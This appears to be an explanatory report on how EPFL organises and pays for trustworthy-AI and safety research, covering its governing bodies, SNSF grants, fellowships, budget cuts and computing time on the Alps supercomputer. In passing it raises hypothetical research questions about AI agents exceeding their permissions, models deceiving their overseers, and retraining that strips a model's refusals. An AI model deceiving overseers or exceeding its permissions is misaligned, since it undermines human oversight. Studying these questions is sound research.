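# How EPFL organises and pays for research on trustworthy AI

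## The bodies involved and what each one decides

The Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, known by its French initials EPFL, is a public university of science and engineering in western Switzerland. It employs more than 6,500 people and teaches over 12,500 students, according to its job advertisement *Executive Director* (2026). Its researchers work on trustworthy AI, the umbrella term that Swiss institutions use for AI that is reliable, secure, private, transparent, fair and lawful, but EPFL has no institute dedicated to it. Professors run the projects in their own laboratories, and five bodies supply money, computing time, staff or contacts: the EPFL AI Center, the Center for Digital Trust (C4DT), the Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI), the Swiss AI Initiative and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Anyone who wants a safety question studied at EPFL has to know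 which of these bodies can approve which requests.

### A federal university and its professors

EPFL belongs to the ETH Domain, a federally funded group that also includes ETH Zurich and four research institutes. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, has set strategic objectives for the Domain since the 2017–2020 funding period, and Parliament has ultimate oversight, according to *The ETH Domain*, a page by the State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI). The ETH Board sits below the government and is responsible for the Domain's strategic management. It signs a performance agreement with each of the six institutions and divides the federal money among them, according to SERI's *Federal Council's Strategic Objectives for the ETH Domain*.

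That chain of command deals with budgets, infrastructure and broad focus areas, but not individual projects. Switzerland's *Federal Act on the Federal Institutes of Technology* makes EPFL and ETH Zurich autonomous public-law institutions with their own legal personality. Both administer their own affairs and have freedom in teaching, learning and research.

The Act gives this freedom to the university. In its ordinance on professors, the Swiss Confederation (2024) also commits both universities to academic freedom in research. The ordinance leaves most decisions about a professor's employment to the university's president and requires working conditions that can compete with those of the world's leading universities. EPFL's leadership therefore steers research mainly through hiring. Appointing a specialist in computer security instead of a roboticist, for example, influences which questions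 people on campus will study for decades. Once the new professor has a laboratory, the leadership has much less influence, because the professor chooses the question, recruits doctoral students and applies for grants. Funders limit professors' freedom more than administrators do, since questions that nobody will fund mostly go unstudied.

One clause of federal law touches on safety. The Swiss Confederation lists "an evaluation of the consequences of technological applications" among the guiding principles for research in the ETH Domain. A professor who studies the risks of AI can cite this clause, but it does not oblige any particular laboratory to study them.

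### The EPFL AI Center

EPFL opened its AI Center in November 2023 (Rochat, 2023, *Opening of the new EPFL AI Center*). It gave the centre a coordinating role across the campus and promised a focus on "safe and effective AI". Switzerland had just signed, at Britain's AI Safety Summit, the Bletchley Declaration on identifying AI risks and studying them scientifically, and EPFL presented the centre's work as reflecting such efforts.

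Two professors founded the centre and direct it together, while still running their own research. Pascal Frossard is an electrical engineer whose interests include interpretable machine learning, which aims to make a model's workings understandable to people. Marcel Salathé is a digital epidemiologist who contributed to DP3T, a method of contact tracing that protects privacy.

Salathé, one of the centre's two co-directors, has also said publicly that he thinks the worst AI scenarios are overblown. Watson's *«L'IA ne va pas nous tuer»* ("AI is not going to kill us") summarises an interview in which he criticised newspapers for repeating technology executives' warnings without questioning them. He accepted that malicious users, hackers and authoritarian regimes pose real risks, and he wants regulators to identify, quantify and legislate step by step, as they did in aviation. In *L'IA va-t-elle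 nous tuer… ou juste laisser l'Europe sur le bas-côté ?*, Salathé (2026) argued that the alarm mostly helps to close off the market. His opinions don't bind any laboratory, but they could slightly influence which partnerships the centre seeks and which themes it promotes. This may matter to a researcher who wants to study loss of human control over AI.

It is less clear who runs the centre from day to day. Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche was its executive director when the two universities founded SNAI in 2024. On 19 January 2026 EPFL advertised her post as a full-time, fixed-term job. The team list in EPFL AI Center's *Pioneering AI, transforming futures* still lists her in the post, and EPFL does not appear to have announced a successor. She has evidently given up the related role of executive co-director of SNAI, which she originally held for EPFL. EPFL's staff profile *Martin Rajman* gives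 that title to Rajman, a computational linguist and research manager. The profile also lists him in the AI Center, but not as its executive director.

The advertisement also lists the executive director's duties, which are to carry out the centre's strategy with the academic directors and EPFL's management, raise funds, manage relations with companies and agencies, develop technology transfer and supervise the budget. The duties do not include choosing research topics. The team list has 14 names, all with coordinating titles: project managers, an industry liaison officer, a grant specialist, and events and communications staff. These staff are in no position to direct the more than 100 EPFL professors who, by the centre's own count, work on AI and machine learning.

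EPFL's *Organisation Chart 2025* (2025) shows that in December 2025 the centre was one of about two dozen centres and technical platforms under the Vice Presidency for Academic Affairs, alongside the schools that house the laboratories. EPFL has since moved it to the Vice Presidency for Support to Strategic Initiatives. The move may bring the centre closer to fundraising, which that vice presidency also handles, but it gives the centre no authority over the schools.

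The centre controls only postdoctoral fellowships, introductions to companies, events and help with large joint projects. EPFL AI Center's *Advancing AI in Research* promises even the fellows "ample freedom to develop their own research agenda" while they work with several laboratories.

### Seven research initiatives, one of them about safety

The centre groups its scientific interests under seven headings, which EPFL AI Center's *Research initiatives* describes:

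- AI for Health covers clinical tools, drug discovery and the monitoring of patients through digital devices.
- AI for Science uses models to predict, for example, the properties of new materials or the behaviour of the climate.
- AI for Robotics works on machines that learn from their surroundings and from human demonstrations.
- AI for Education develops tutoring systems and new ways to assess students.
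- AI and Sustainability applies AI to saving energy and reducing waste, and also tries to make AI itself more efficient.
- AI Fundamentals covers algorithms, mathematics and experiments that help researchers understand how models behave.
- AI for Society aims at AI that is ethical, safe, trustworthy and in line with the values of society.

AI for Society is the centre's one "transversal" theme, meaning that it should run through the other six. Researchers on a health project, for example, would handle privacy and fairness as part of their medical work instead of passing those problems to a separate team. A good argument for this is that the people who build a diagnostic tool know best where it can fail. But a duty shared by every project can end up as nobody's main job, and some safety questions don't belong to any application. For example, whether a general-purpose language model would deceive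 its overseers isn't specific to health or robotics, though it might fit under AI Fundamentals.

The centre's description lists no leader, staff or budget for AI for Society or for any of the other six themes, and no title on the team list refers to AI for Society. The theme may draw on funds that the centre does not itemise, but researchers would do better to treat it as a statement of priorities and look for money elsewhere.

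### The joint bodies with ETH Zurich

EPFL does not control the largest resources alone. In December 2023, EPFL and ETH Zurich launched the Swiss AI Initiative to build large open AI models, starting with 10 million GPU hours. (A GPU hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.) In 2024 they founded SNAI to run it. The ETH Board's founding announcement, *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*, describes a jointly led institute with equal numbers from each university on its supervisory, management and research bodies. Alexander Ilic of the ETH AI Center was to manage it with Schwiderski-Grosche, whom Rajman has since replaced. On EPFL's side, SNAI is barely a separate organisation, since the directory lists it as a unit inside the AI Center.

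The ETH Board gave the initiative CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028, and the universities and outside funders add to that. The Board's grant is CHF 5 million a year, or only about CHF 70,000 for each of the 70-odd professors cited in the announcement, if divided evenly. Computing time is scarcer than money. The projects run on the Alps supercomputer, which has more than 10,000 processors, so 10 million GPU hours would occupy the whole machine for up to six weeks.

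A steering committee decides who gets these resources. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Organization*, it has six voting members, three from each university: Ana Klimovic, Andreas Krause and Siddhartha Mishra for ETH Zurich, and Martin Jaggi, Antoine Bosselut and Frossard for EPFL. Ilic and Rajman form the executive committee, and four vice presidents, two from each university, meet as a Partners Assembly. Of all the bodies around EPFL's laboratories, the steering committee comes closest to choosing research topics, because it also shapes the initiative's areas of activity. It can turn down a request for computing time on Alps, but professors who can manage with smaller machines do not need its consent.

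CSCS develops and operates Alps. Its representative on the steering committee, Joost VandeVondele, is a non-voting observer, so CSCS does not decide which of the initiative's projects get to use Alps.

Frossard directs the AI Center with Salathé and votes on the steering committee. He is also academic co-director of the Swiss Data Science Center, according to his entry in EPFL's publication archive, Infoscience (*Frossard, Pascal*). As his posts illustrate, coordination happens largely because the same few people serve on several bodies. This is quick and takes few resources, and it makes a good relationship with those people more useful than any formal route.

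### C4DT

The Center for Digital Trust (C4DT) has a narrower subject and a more commercial membership. Its *About us* page lists 14 industry partners and 46 EPFL laboratories, along with civil society groups and policymakers. C4DT helps companies take up research on digital trust, informs decision-makers about the subject and does policy work in Switzerland and abroad. The laboratories are members of an alliance and remain under their own professors. C4DT can put them in touch with a company that has a problem to solve, or get them a hearing with officials.

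| Body | What it controls | Where its authority stops |
|---|---|---|
| EPFL AI Center | Fellowships, coordinating staff, company contacts | Cannot assign a topic to a laboratory |
| C4DT | Contacts with 14 companies and with policymakers | Cannot make a member laboratory take on a project |
| SNAI | Management of the Swiss AI Initiative, with funds from both universities and outside sources | Needs EPFL and ETH Zurich to agree |
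| Swiss AI Initiative | Computing time, CHF 20 million for 2025–2028, areas of activity | Can refuse resources, but cannot forbid research done without them |
| CSCS | Operation of the Alps supercomputer | Has no vote on the initiative's steering committee |

The right-hand column is partly inferred from the universities' legal freedom and from these bodies' own descriptions of their tasks, which do not include giving orders to professors.

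### Trustworthy AI, AI safety and security

Swiss documents use "trustworthy", "safe" and "secure" almost interchangeably, so a reader from the AI safety field can easily mistake one for another.

Trustworthy AI is the broadest of the terms. Typical questions are whether a model that examines photographs of skin works as well on dark skin as on light, and whether a doctor can see why it reached its conclusion. AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, including misuse, loss of human control and systems that pursue unintended goals. A safety researcher might ask whether an AI agent that works unattended for several hours ever exceeds the permissions its operator gave it, and whether a supervisor would notice in time. Security is about adversaries, and a security researcher might ask whether an outsider can recover a patient's records from a model that a hospital trained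 on them.

These fields overlap most where an attacker is also trying to cause serious harm. Tricking a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon is a security problem because it breaks the chatbot's defences, and a safety problem because it is dangerous misuse. Without an attacker, a problem can fall under one field and not the others. An agent that exceeds its permissions on its own raises a safety question even if no one has tampered with it, and a credit model that treats women unfairly is untrustworthy even if it doesn't threaten a catastrophe.

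The distinction affects funding as well as terminology. In its first phase, which ran to September 2024, the Swiss AI Initiative had separate themes for "Human-AI alignment" (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or society intend) and "LLM security, red teaming & privacy" (red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults). The Initiative's *Leveraging the world's most AI-capable supercomputer* lists Ash and Gulcehre as the professors in charge of alignment, and Troncoso and Tramèr as those in charge of security. Putting named professors in charge is a firmer commitment than the AI Center's transversal theme, since they can answer for the results.

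The language model promised in the SNAI announcement was to be "aligned with Swiss values, such as trustworthiness, open source and transparency". Open source is a way of publishing a model, not a goal a model could have, so the phrase describes the project's policy and we learn little from it about research on alignment in the technical sense.

### From question to release

Suppose a professor at EPFL wants to know how easily a few hours of extra training can make an open language model stop refusing dangerous requests. The professor can pursue the question without anyone's approval, but has to obtain what the work requires, usually in the following order.

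A professor can hire a doctoral student on a grant, or host a postdoctoral fellow of the AI Center, alone or with colleagues. Ren Bin, a current fellow who works on 3D and spatial intelligence, has three hosts, according to EPFL AI Center's *Our Fellows & Researchers*. The latest call for fellows, which closes on 9 November 2026, describes the programme's purpose as furthering the "capabilities and applications" of AI in scientific fields, so a candidate with a safety project would have to rely on the freedom fellows have once they arrive.

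An experiment on a small model may fit on the laboratory's own processors or on the computing platforms that EPFL runs for its researchers. A larger experiment needs the Alps supercomputer, and the laboratory has to apply for computing time under the Swiss AI Initiative's rules.

Partners are optional. The AI Center can introduce the professor to companies such as Swisscom and Google, which both support SNAI, and C4DT can introduce its own members. A company may contribute money or a realistic test case, and will have its own view of which faults are worth finding.

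In the last step, the professor publishes a paper, which goes into Infoscience, and may also release code or a modified model. SNAI's researchers have committed to open-sourcing their models whenever possible. Their main product so far is Apertus, the open language model that EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS built together. In September 2026 the Apertus team made version 1.5 available in Lumo, the AI assistant of the Swiss technology company Proton. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reported that the researchers would get direct feedback from real-world use for the first time.

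## Paying for researchers: Swiss grants, fellowships and foreign money

A professor who wants to find out how easily extra training removes a model's refusals has to hire someone to run the experiments, usually a doctoral student or a postdoctoral researcher. The professor would probably start with the university's own money, then apply to the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the main public funder of projects that academics propose. If the SNSF rejects the application or its grant doesn't cover the rest, the professor can turn to fellowships, companies, the European Union and foreign foundations.

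### The laboratory's own money

EPFL pays its professors' salaries and gives laboratories a basic budget for staff and equipment. Nobody outside the laboratory reviews projects funded this way, so a professor can start one within days and drop it within weeks. This suits pilot studies, such as having a doctoral student already on the payroll retrain a small open model on a few hundred harmful answers to test whether it stops refusing harmful requests. If it does, the professor has preliminary evidence for a grant application.

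EPFL also lists 19 internal funding programmes. Going by their titles, three concern security or cyber-defence, two sustainability and two humanitarian action. None has AI safety in its title.

### Applying to the SNSF

Project Funding is the SNSF's largest scheme, and applicants choose their own topics. According to the SNSF's *Project Funding*, they must normally have held a doctorate for at least four years and work at least half-time in research, including teaching and management, at an eligible Swiss institution. Senior researchers, not just professors, can therefore apply if they can take full responsibility for a project and its staff.

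A grant lasts one to four years and pays up to CHF 250,000 per applicant per year on average, of which at most CHF 200,000 can go on staff. A professor who applies alone can get up to CHF 1 million over four years. Groups of three or more share a maximum of CHF 3 million, so adding a fourth applicant to a four-year project does not raise the limit. Each researcher may submit only one proposal in twelve months and hold at most two project grants at a time. If they hold two, one must be a joint project with researchers abroad under an agreement between national funders.

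The application consists mainly of a research plan, a budget and a data management plan. In engineering and the natural sciences, the SNSF wants it in English, which gives it a wider choice of reviewers. The applicant also selects disciplines and keywords, which the SNSF uses to decide who judges the proposal. The study of refusals could be submitted as machine learning or as computer security, and the reviewers would know different literatures. An interdisciplinary panel is a third option, but only for projects that combine disciplines in a way that is not yet common. The SNSF reports similar success rates across its panels, so an applicant would gain little by presenting an ordinary computer science project as interdisciplinary.

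Evaluating an application takes about six months. According to the SNSF's *Evaluation procedure*, staff first check that the application meets the formal rules. At least two outside reviewers, most of whom work abroad, then score it independently on criteria such as relevance, originality and the applicant's expertise. Scores range from 1 (few strengths and many serious weaknesses) to 9 (convincing in every respect). Applicants can name people they do not want as reviewers if they have objective reasons.

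At least two members of an SNSF panel then read the proposal and the reviews. They judge whether the reviews are sound, usually check the budget, and recommend a score. Since 1 October 2026, the project has counted for roughly two-thirds of the overall assessment and the researcher for one-third. This should help a professor who has a good idea about safety but has published little on it.

The panel meets to discuss the proposals, though it can skip the clearly weak ones. Members vote electronically and cannot see each other's scores until everyone has voted.

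The SNSF doesn't simply average the votes. Some members are stricter than others, and some can't vote on certain proposals because of a conflict of interest, so a plain average would depend partly on who happened to vote. It uses a Bayesian statistical model instead. In simplified form, the model treats each vote as a sum:

score = overall average + quality of the proposal + leniency of the voter + chance

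The model estimates the quality term from all the votes together, so a 7 from a member who usually gives 5 counts for more than a 7 from a member who usually gives 7. Since the estimates are uncertain, the model also calculates how likely each proposal is to be better than each of the others. With only three proposals, the one on refusals might have a 90% chance of being better than the first rival and a 40% chance of being better than the second. Its expected rank would then be 1 plus each rival's chance of being better, or 1 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.7.

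A committee of the SNSF's Research Council decides how far down the ranking to fund proposals. If this funding line falls within a group of proposals of the same quality, the committee can draw lots among them or reject them all. Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress* reported that lots had decided 4.5% of project applications up to that point. When researchers have had two panels judge the same proposals, the panels have agreed only weakly, so chance probably plays a large part near the line even without a draw.

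Rejected applicants receive the reasons, can read the anonymised reviews and usually learn which fifth of the ranking they were in. If they think the procedure went wrong, they can ask the SNSF to reconsider or appeal to the Federal Administrative Court within 30 days. Those who lost the draw may resubmit at the next call, while other rejected applicants have to wait a year from their last submission.

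SNSF project grants have quickly become harder to win. The SNSF approved 36% of project proposals in 2024 and 30% in 2025, according to its *Annual report 2025*. In the autumn 2025 call, it approved only 24.5% of 1,408 proposals and awarded CHF 324 million, or about CHF 940,000 per project, according to the SNSF's *From AI advice to fascism*. Rising demand explains most of the fall. The SNSF received 1,451 applications requesting CHF 1.3 billion in October 2025, compared with 944 requesting CHF 774 million in 2021 (SNSF, 2025).

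The SNSF responded by limiting applicants to one proposal a year. In *Greater demand, fewer financial resources*, it said it wanted to stabilise success rates and give at least one grant to more outstanding researchers. The limit also means that a rejected applicant can't submit another proposal that year. If each proposal had an independent 24.5% chance of success, 43% of applicants would still have no grant after three yearly attempts. Good applicants will do better than that, and the limit may raise the success rate, but a professor can't count on winning a grant when planning a research group.

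The rules don't disadvantage safety research, but the timetable affects which questions are worth proposing. A plan to test a particular commercial model would be out of date before the student arrived. It would be more useful to study why extra training removes a model's refusals, or to look for a training method that resists this, because those questions would still matter when the models change.

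It is hard to say how much SNSF money already goes to such questions. The SNSF says it has supported more than 1,300 AI-related projects over ten years, but "AI-related" could include a biology project that uses a neural network to classify cells. The SNSF's funding data are public, so a professor can at least check which laboratories have a grant on a similar question before writing a proposal.

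Researchers setting up their first group can apply for an SNSF Starting Grant, which is larger and harder to get. According to the SNSF's *Grant summary of call deadline 2025-01-15* (2025), 41 of 391 proposals succeeded. In mathematics, natural sciences and engineering, 11 of 131 succeeded (8.4%), and the winners received about CHF 1.8 million each.

### Fellowships from the AI Center

With a fellowship, the candidate applies and the professor agrees to be the host. The obvious ones to try are the EPFL AI Center's postdoctoral fellowships, which the Swiss AI Initiative helps to fund. *EPFL AI Center and Swiss AI Initiative Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026-2027* (Ogar, 2026) republished the terms of the 2026 call. Candidates need a doctorate, no more than two years old, in a field relevant to AI, or must finish one before they start. They also need the support of two professors affiliated with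 the centre, and EPFL gives priority to external candidates.

In its previous call, EPFL (2025) required fellows to work with at least two laboratories and limited the fellowship to two years. The topic has to fit the activities of the centre or the Swiss AI Initiative.

EPFL selects fellows mainly for excellence, which it measures by academic record and professional accomplishments. The SNSF gives more weight to the project than to the person, and the fellowships appear to do the opposite, so a candidate with a brilliant record in another field may well beat someone with a better idea about safety. EPFL describes the programme as highly competitive but gives no success rate in the call.

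The fellowship programme pays only about half of the fellow's salary, and the host laboratories pay the rest. The SNSF's *Annex XII* gives a range of CHF 80,000 to 110,000 for postdoctoral salaries before 2026. If EPFL's salaries are similar, the hosts pay about CHF 40,000 to 55,000 a year per fellow, before social contributions. The EPFL text of 2025 described the programme as covering the salary. If EPFL meant this literally, fellows became much more expensive for their hosts between calls.

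Fellows need two professors who are willing to spend part of their own budgets on the topic, which in practice limits the "ample freedom" the centre promises. On top of the salary, a fellow can get up to CHF 5,000 a year for research costs, publication fees and travel. That might pay for a conference or two, but not for many experiments on rented processors.

In 2025, EPFL asked applicants to consider the effects of their work on society, and named bias, privacy and fairness as issues that fellows should examine critically. Applicants can easily make the case for projects on these subjects. A candidate who wants to study whether models deceive their overseers can also apply, but would have to find two hosts interested in the question.

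The EPFL AI Center also ran a fellowship programme in 2026 for doctoral students in their second to fourth years. An affiliated professor had to apply for them with a short research proposal. The money supports the salaries of students already at EPFL, so it relieves a laboratory's budget but can't pay for a new student.

### Money for cyber-defence

The Cyber-Defence Campus, a research unit of the federal defence procurement office armasuisse, has offered fellowships jointly with EPFL since 2020. They are meant to train researchers in Switzerland and speed up work on security and privacy, according to the campus's *CYD Campus Fellowships* (2026), which announced the 14th call with a deadline of 19 August 2026.

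The Cyber-Defence (CYD) Campus fellowships support master's students for six months, doctoral students for up to four years with a possible fifth, and postdoctoral researchers for up to two years, according to EuroTech Universities' *14th call for applications for cyber defence campus fellowships*. A separate fellowship for turning research into a product pays up to CHF 130,000 over 12 months and has no deadline, according to *EPFL - CYD fellowships* from the Università della Svizzera italiana in Lugano.

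Candidates propose their own projects, but with less freedom than at the SNSF. According to EPFL's *CYD Distinguished Postdoctoral Fellowships*, postdoctoral candidates must show that their work could make a significant difference to Swiss cyber-defence, and the call lists priority topics. Candidates also need a professor's endorsement and must join a different laboratory from the one where they did their doctorate. Doctoral fellows work at the Campus, supervised by a professor, in fields that include AI and privacy, according to USI's *EPFL - CYD Doctoral Fellowships*.

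This route suits research questions that involve an attacker, such as whether outsiders can extract private data from a model or plant instructions that an AI agent will follow. The study of refusals might also qualify, because an adversary could download an open model and retrain it. It would be harder to make the case for studying agents that exceed their permissions without anyone's interference, and even harder for studying unfair credit scoring.

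### Projects with a company: Innosuisse

Innosuisse, the federal innovation agency, co-funds joint projects between university laboratories and companies. The professor and the company have to agree on the topic, and the company has to want the result enough to pay part of the cost. This funding suits the later stages of research, such as turning a method that detects manipulated inputs into a tool for a bank, but is poorly suited to finding out whether a danger exists, unless a company is already worried about it.

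Innosuisse and the SNSF also run a joint programme called BRIDGE for work between basic research and a product. The SNSF says the two agencies want BRIDGE to put results into practice faster and to fund more social innovation. A tool that helps public bodies check whether their algorithms are fair might fit, even though it has a smaller market than most products.

### European grants

Swiss researchers can again compete for European money. In 2024 the EU still excluded them from key parts of Horizon Europe, its main research programme. The SNSF awarded substitute grants on the government's behalf, worth CHF 235 million in 2023 and CHF 189 million in 2024, according to its *Annual report 2024*. The EU gradually readmitted Swiss researchers during 2024 and 2025, and the substitute grants fell to CHF 18 million in 2025. In June 2026 the Swiss parliament approved another €58.3 million for EU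 programmes, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament grants millions for EU research projects* (2026).

The European Research Council (ERC) is the most important part of Horizon Europe for a professor with an idea. Applicants choose their own topics, and scientists judge the proposals. In most of the programme's other calls, the European Commission sets the topics, and universities and companies from several countries apply together.

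EPFL has already won ERC money for research that bears on safety. Machado (2026) reported in *Matthieu Wyart awarded ERC Synergy Grant* that Wyart, a physicist, will receive €4 million over six years for his part in DeCoR, a project he shares with a linguist in Barcelona and a data scientist in Trieste. Synergy Grants go to teams of two to four lead researchers and are normally worth up to €10 million.

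DeCoR starts from the observation that when a model processes a sentence, its translation and a picture of the same scene, the activity deep inside the network converges on the same abstract representation. Nobody knows how this shared representation works. The team wants to extract it from many models and break it down into concepts and the relations between them. Wyart's group will use statistical physics and simple artificial languages to explain why the representation appears during training.

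DeCoR is basic research on how networks encode meaning, and safety is one of several possible benefits. If it succeeds, researchers could better tell what a model represents internally when it gives an answer, which would be useful for detecting deception. Safety researchers can also learn from how the project was presented to funders, because a question that linguists and physicists care about too has more potential supporters than one that interests only people worried about AI.

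European grants are hard to win. Science Business' *Data corner horizon success rates are dropping* reports an overall Horizon Europe success rate of 12% for 2025, based on about a third of that year's calls. The ERC's rate may well differ. Because of the odds and the size of the grants, applying for one makes more sense for a large question that will take five or six years than for an experiment that one student could finish in two.

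### Foundations abroad

Swiss and European public funders mostly wait for someone to propose a safety project, while a few foreign foundations actively look for projects to fund. Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic organisation, funds technical research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, even though they have weaker commercial reasons to pay for basic safety science than for better products. Schmidt Sciences wants academics to do more of this work.

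In its research agenda, Schmidt Sciences aims to learn why models still learn goals that fail under pressure or in unfamiliar situations, to develop tests and interventions that work beyond the case they were designed for, and to find ways of overseeing systems whose work humans can't check directly. The projects it features include "Long-Term Safety Behavior of Agents" and "Tracing and Eliminating Harmful Capabilities Across Model Generations". The professor's study of refusals would fit among them.

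Schmidt Sciences publishes these titles without the researchers' institutions, so its list doesn't show whether EPFL received a grant. Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, also pays for technical AI safety research, as do some government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

Foundations like these are the most natural funders for a professor studying misalignment in the narrow sense, because they already believe the subject matters. But a foundation can change its priorities whenever its donors or staff do, and a doctoral student needs four years of salary, so the professor would want the whole sum promised in writing before hiring anyone.

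### What two doctoral students cost

Suppose the professor wants to hire two doctoral students for four years. One will measure how much extra training it takes to remove refusals from models of different sizes, and the other will look for a training method that makes refusals harder to remove.

EPFL has paid all doctoral students CHF 55,000 a year since May 2024, according to its *SNSF is increasing the minimum salaries for doctoral students*. The SNSF's new minimum of CHF 50,000 from January 2026 therefore did not change their pay. Employers also pay social contributions on top of the salary, which the University of Fribourg's *Salary Rates for SNSF Budgeting* puts at 19% for SNSF applications. EPFL's rate is probably close to that.

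- Salaries: 2 students × 4 years × CHF 55,000 = CHF 440,000
- Social contributions at 19%: CHF 83,600
- Travel, equipment and publication costs, assuming CHF 10,000 per student a year: CHF 80,000
- Total: CHF 603,600

The total excludes the professor's salary, computing time on Alps, and EPFL's indirect costs, such as buildings and administration. The SNSF pays universities a separate contribution towards indirect costs.

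A single SNSF grant could cover all of this. The two students would cost about CHF 131,000 a year in salaries and contributions, well below the limit of CHF 200,000 for staff. Even a third student would fit, with CHF 3,650 a year to spare. The greater risks for the professor are therefore failing to win a grant and delays to a thesis. The SNSF pays doctoral students for four years at most, and the laboratory has to find any remaining salary itself.

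| Route | What it could pay | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own budget | A pilot study, or a gap of some months | The professor has money to spare |
| SNSF project grant | Everything | About one proposal in four succeeded in autumn 2025 |
| AI Center postdoctoral fellowship | Nothing | It does not pay for doctoral students |
| AI Center doctoral fellowship | Salary support from the second year | The student is already at EPFL |
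| Cyber-Defence doctoral fellowship | One student for up to four years | The project matters to Swiss cyber-defence |
| Innosuisse | Part of the cost | A company wants the result |
| ERC grant | Everything, within a larger project | The question is big enough |
| Foreign foundation | Possibly everything | The topic fits its agenda |

The professor can apply to several of these at once but has to tell the SNSF about the other applications, and the SNSF won't consider a project that someone else already funds in full. The professor might sensibly apply to the SNSF for both students and also encourage a strong candidate to apply for a Cyber-Defence fellowship. If only the fellowship is granted, half the project can start while the professor waits to reapply for the other half.

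### Federal savings

The Swiss government has been trying to slow the growth of its spending, including on research. Under its service agreement with the SNSF, it is to pay CHF 4,964 million for 2025 to 2028, but Parliament decides the actual amount each year. In 2025, the SNSF received a quarter less than agreed for its additional tasks and for measures that complement Horizon Europe.

The government then included a larger cut in its relief package for 2027, a set of savings across the federal budget. The Federal Department of Finance's *Entlastungspaket 2027* proposed taking CHF 139 million from the SNSF's federal contribution in 2028, when planned spending was CHF 1,239 million. The department argued that research subsidies had grown disproportionately over the previous 15 years and that the government had created new funding schemes. The SNSF replied in a statement on Presseportal that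 cuts of more than 10% a year would massively weaken Switzerland as a centre of knowledge.

The finance department looked back over 15 years, while the SNSF referred to recent years, in which its federal funding rose only moderately and applicants' requests rose by 69%. A funder can grow faster than the rest of the budget and still turn down more good projects than before. In its argument, the department explained why it thought research could bear a cut but didn't address what happens to the rejected projects.

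Parliament passed the package in spring 2026, according to economiesuisse's *Federal Council announces austerity measures after EP27* (2026). The cut to the SNSF is now 5%, or around CHF 200 million over 2027 to 2029, about half of what the government first wanted. If all of it came out of Project Funding, the SNSF could award about 70 fewer average-sized grants a year. The actual reduction will be smaller, because the SNSF is also pausing, reducing or ending other schemes. Higher pay for doctoral students will use some of the remaining money. The SNSF's *Salary increase for doctoral students* put the cost at CHF 52 million, which the SNSF planned to cover by concentrating its resources.

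EPFL also faces cuts to its own budget. Swissinfo reported that the government's plan would have taken CHF 78 million a year from ETH Zurich and EPFL from 2027. Students, university staff and lecturers jointly protested, complaining that the government had relied on a single expert report and hadn't consulted those affected. Parliament changed the package before passing it, so EPFL's actual loss may differ from what the government proposed. Any cut would hurt the basic budgets that pay for pilot studies and half the cost of each AI Center fellow, just as SNSF grants are getting harder to win.

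In April 2026 the government announced further savings for 2027, including across-the-board cuts, because the relief package had not closed the deficit. It dropped these plans in June, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government rules out further budget cuts for 2027* (2026). Moneycab's *Nationalratskommission sagt Nein zum Bundesbudget für 2027* attributed the change to billions in extra tax revenue that the government expected. The cuts in the relief package remained.

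On 3 December 2026 the National Council, the larger chamber of Parliament, then rejected the 2027 budget by 113 votes to 65, according to Moneycab's *Nationalrat lehnt Voranschlag 2027 mit klarem Mehr ab*. The right had wanted savings on foreign aid, asylum and federal staff, and the left had wanted more money for the climate and development aid and less for arms. Neither side's objections concerned research. The Council of States, the smaller chamber, has to start again from the government's proposal, and if it approves a budget, the National Council will hold a second debate on 14 December.

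## Getting computing time on the Alps supercomputer

The budget of about CHF 600,000 for two doctoral students does not include computing time on Alps, which the Swiss AI Initiative awards separately. The student measuring how much extra training it takes to remove a model's refusals could manage with a few processors, while the student looking for a training method that makes refusals harder to remove might need a hundred or more for months.

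### Which experiments need a supercomputer

The cost of an experiment depends mostly on how much training it involves. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

calculations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and parts of words it trains on. The GPU hours below follow from this rule, on the realistic assumption that each processor on Alps sustains 300 trillion calculations a second.

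| Experiment | Tokens | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a finished model of 8 billion parameters on 500 harmful answers, three times over | 750,000 | 0.03 (two minutes) |
| Train a model of 1 billion parameters from scratch | 100 billion | about 560 |
| Train a model of 8 billion parameters from scratch, briefly | 1 trillion | about 44,000 |
| Train the same model for as long as a developer might | 15 trillion | about 670,000 |

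Removing a model's refusals takes little computing time because the student needs only a few hundred short texts to train it. Loading the model and testing it afterwards take longer than the training. Even at 20 GPU hours per trial, a high estimate, 250 trials on models of different sizes would use only 5,000 GPU hours. Many other safety experiments involve no training. Researchers who study the inner workings of an open model can usually load it on a few processors, and those who attack a commercial chatbot use the company's machines.

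The second student could also start from a finished model, but some of the more interesting methods change the training from the beginning. One is to remove texts about weapons from the training data, so that the model has less knowledge of them for anyone to unlock later. To test this, the student has to train one model from scratch on the filtered texts and another on the unfiltered texts. If each model has 8 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, the two would take about 1.3 million GPU hours in total.

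The student could sensibly start with models of 1 billion parameters, since comparing ten versions would take about 5,600 GPU hours. But a model that small may know too little about weapons to be dangerous, so a method that seems to work on it could still fail on a larger one. The initiative has supported safety work that needs a lot of computing time as well as work that needs less. The Swiss AI Initiative's *All Projects* includes one project on a safer way of training models from scratch and another on evaluating their safety and legal compliance.

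### How many GPU hours there are

CSCS provided the Swiss AI Initiative's initial GPU hours, according to the initiative's *4th Large Project Call*. The initiative now plans to distribute 10 to 20 million GPU hours a year.

A grant of 500,000 GPU hours is enough to run about 57 GPUs non-stop for a year (8,760 hours each). At an assumed commercial price of CHF 2 an hour, it would be worth CHF 1 million, as much as the largest grant the SNSF gives to a single applicant.

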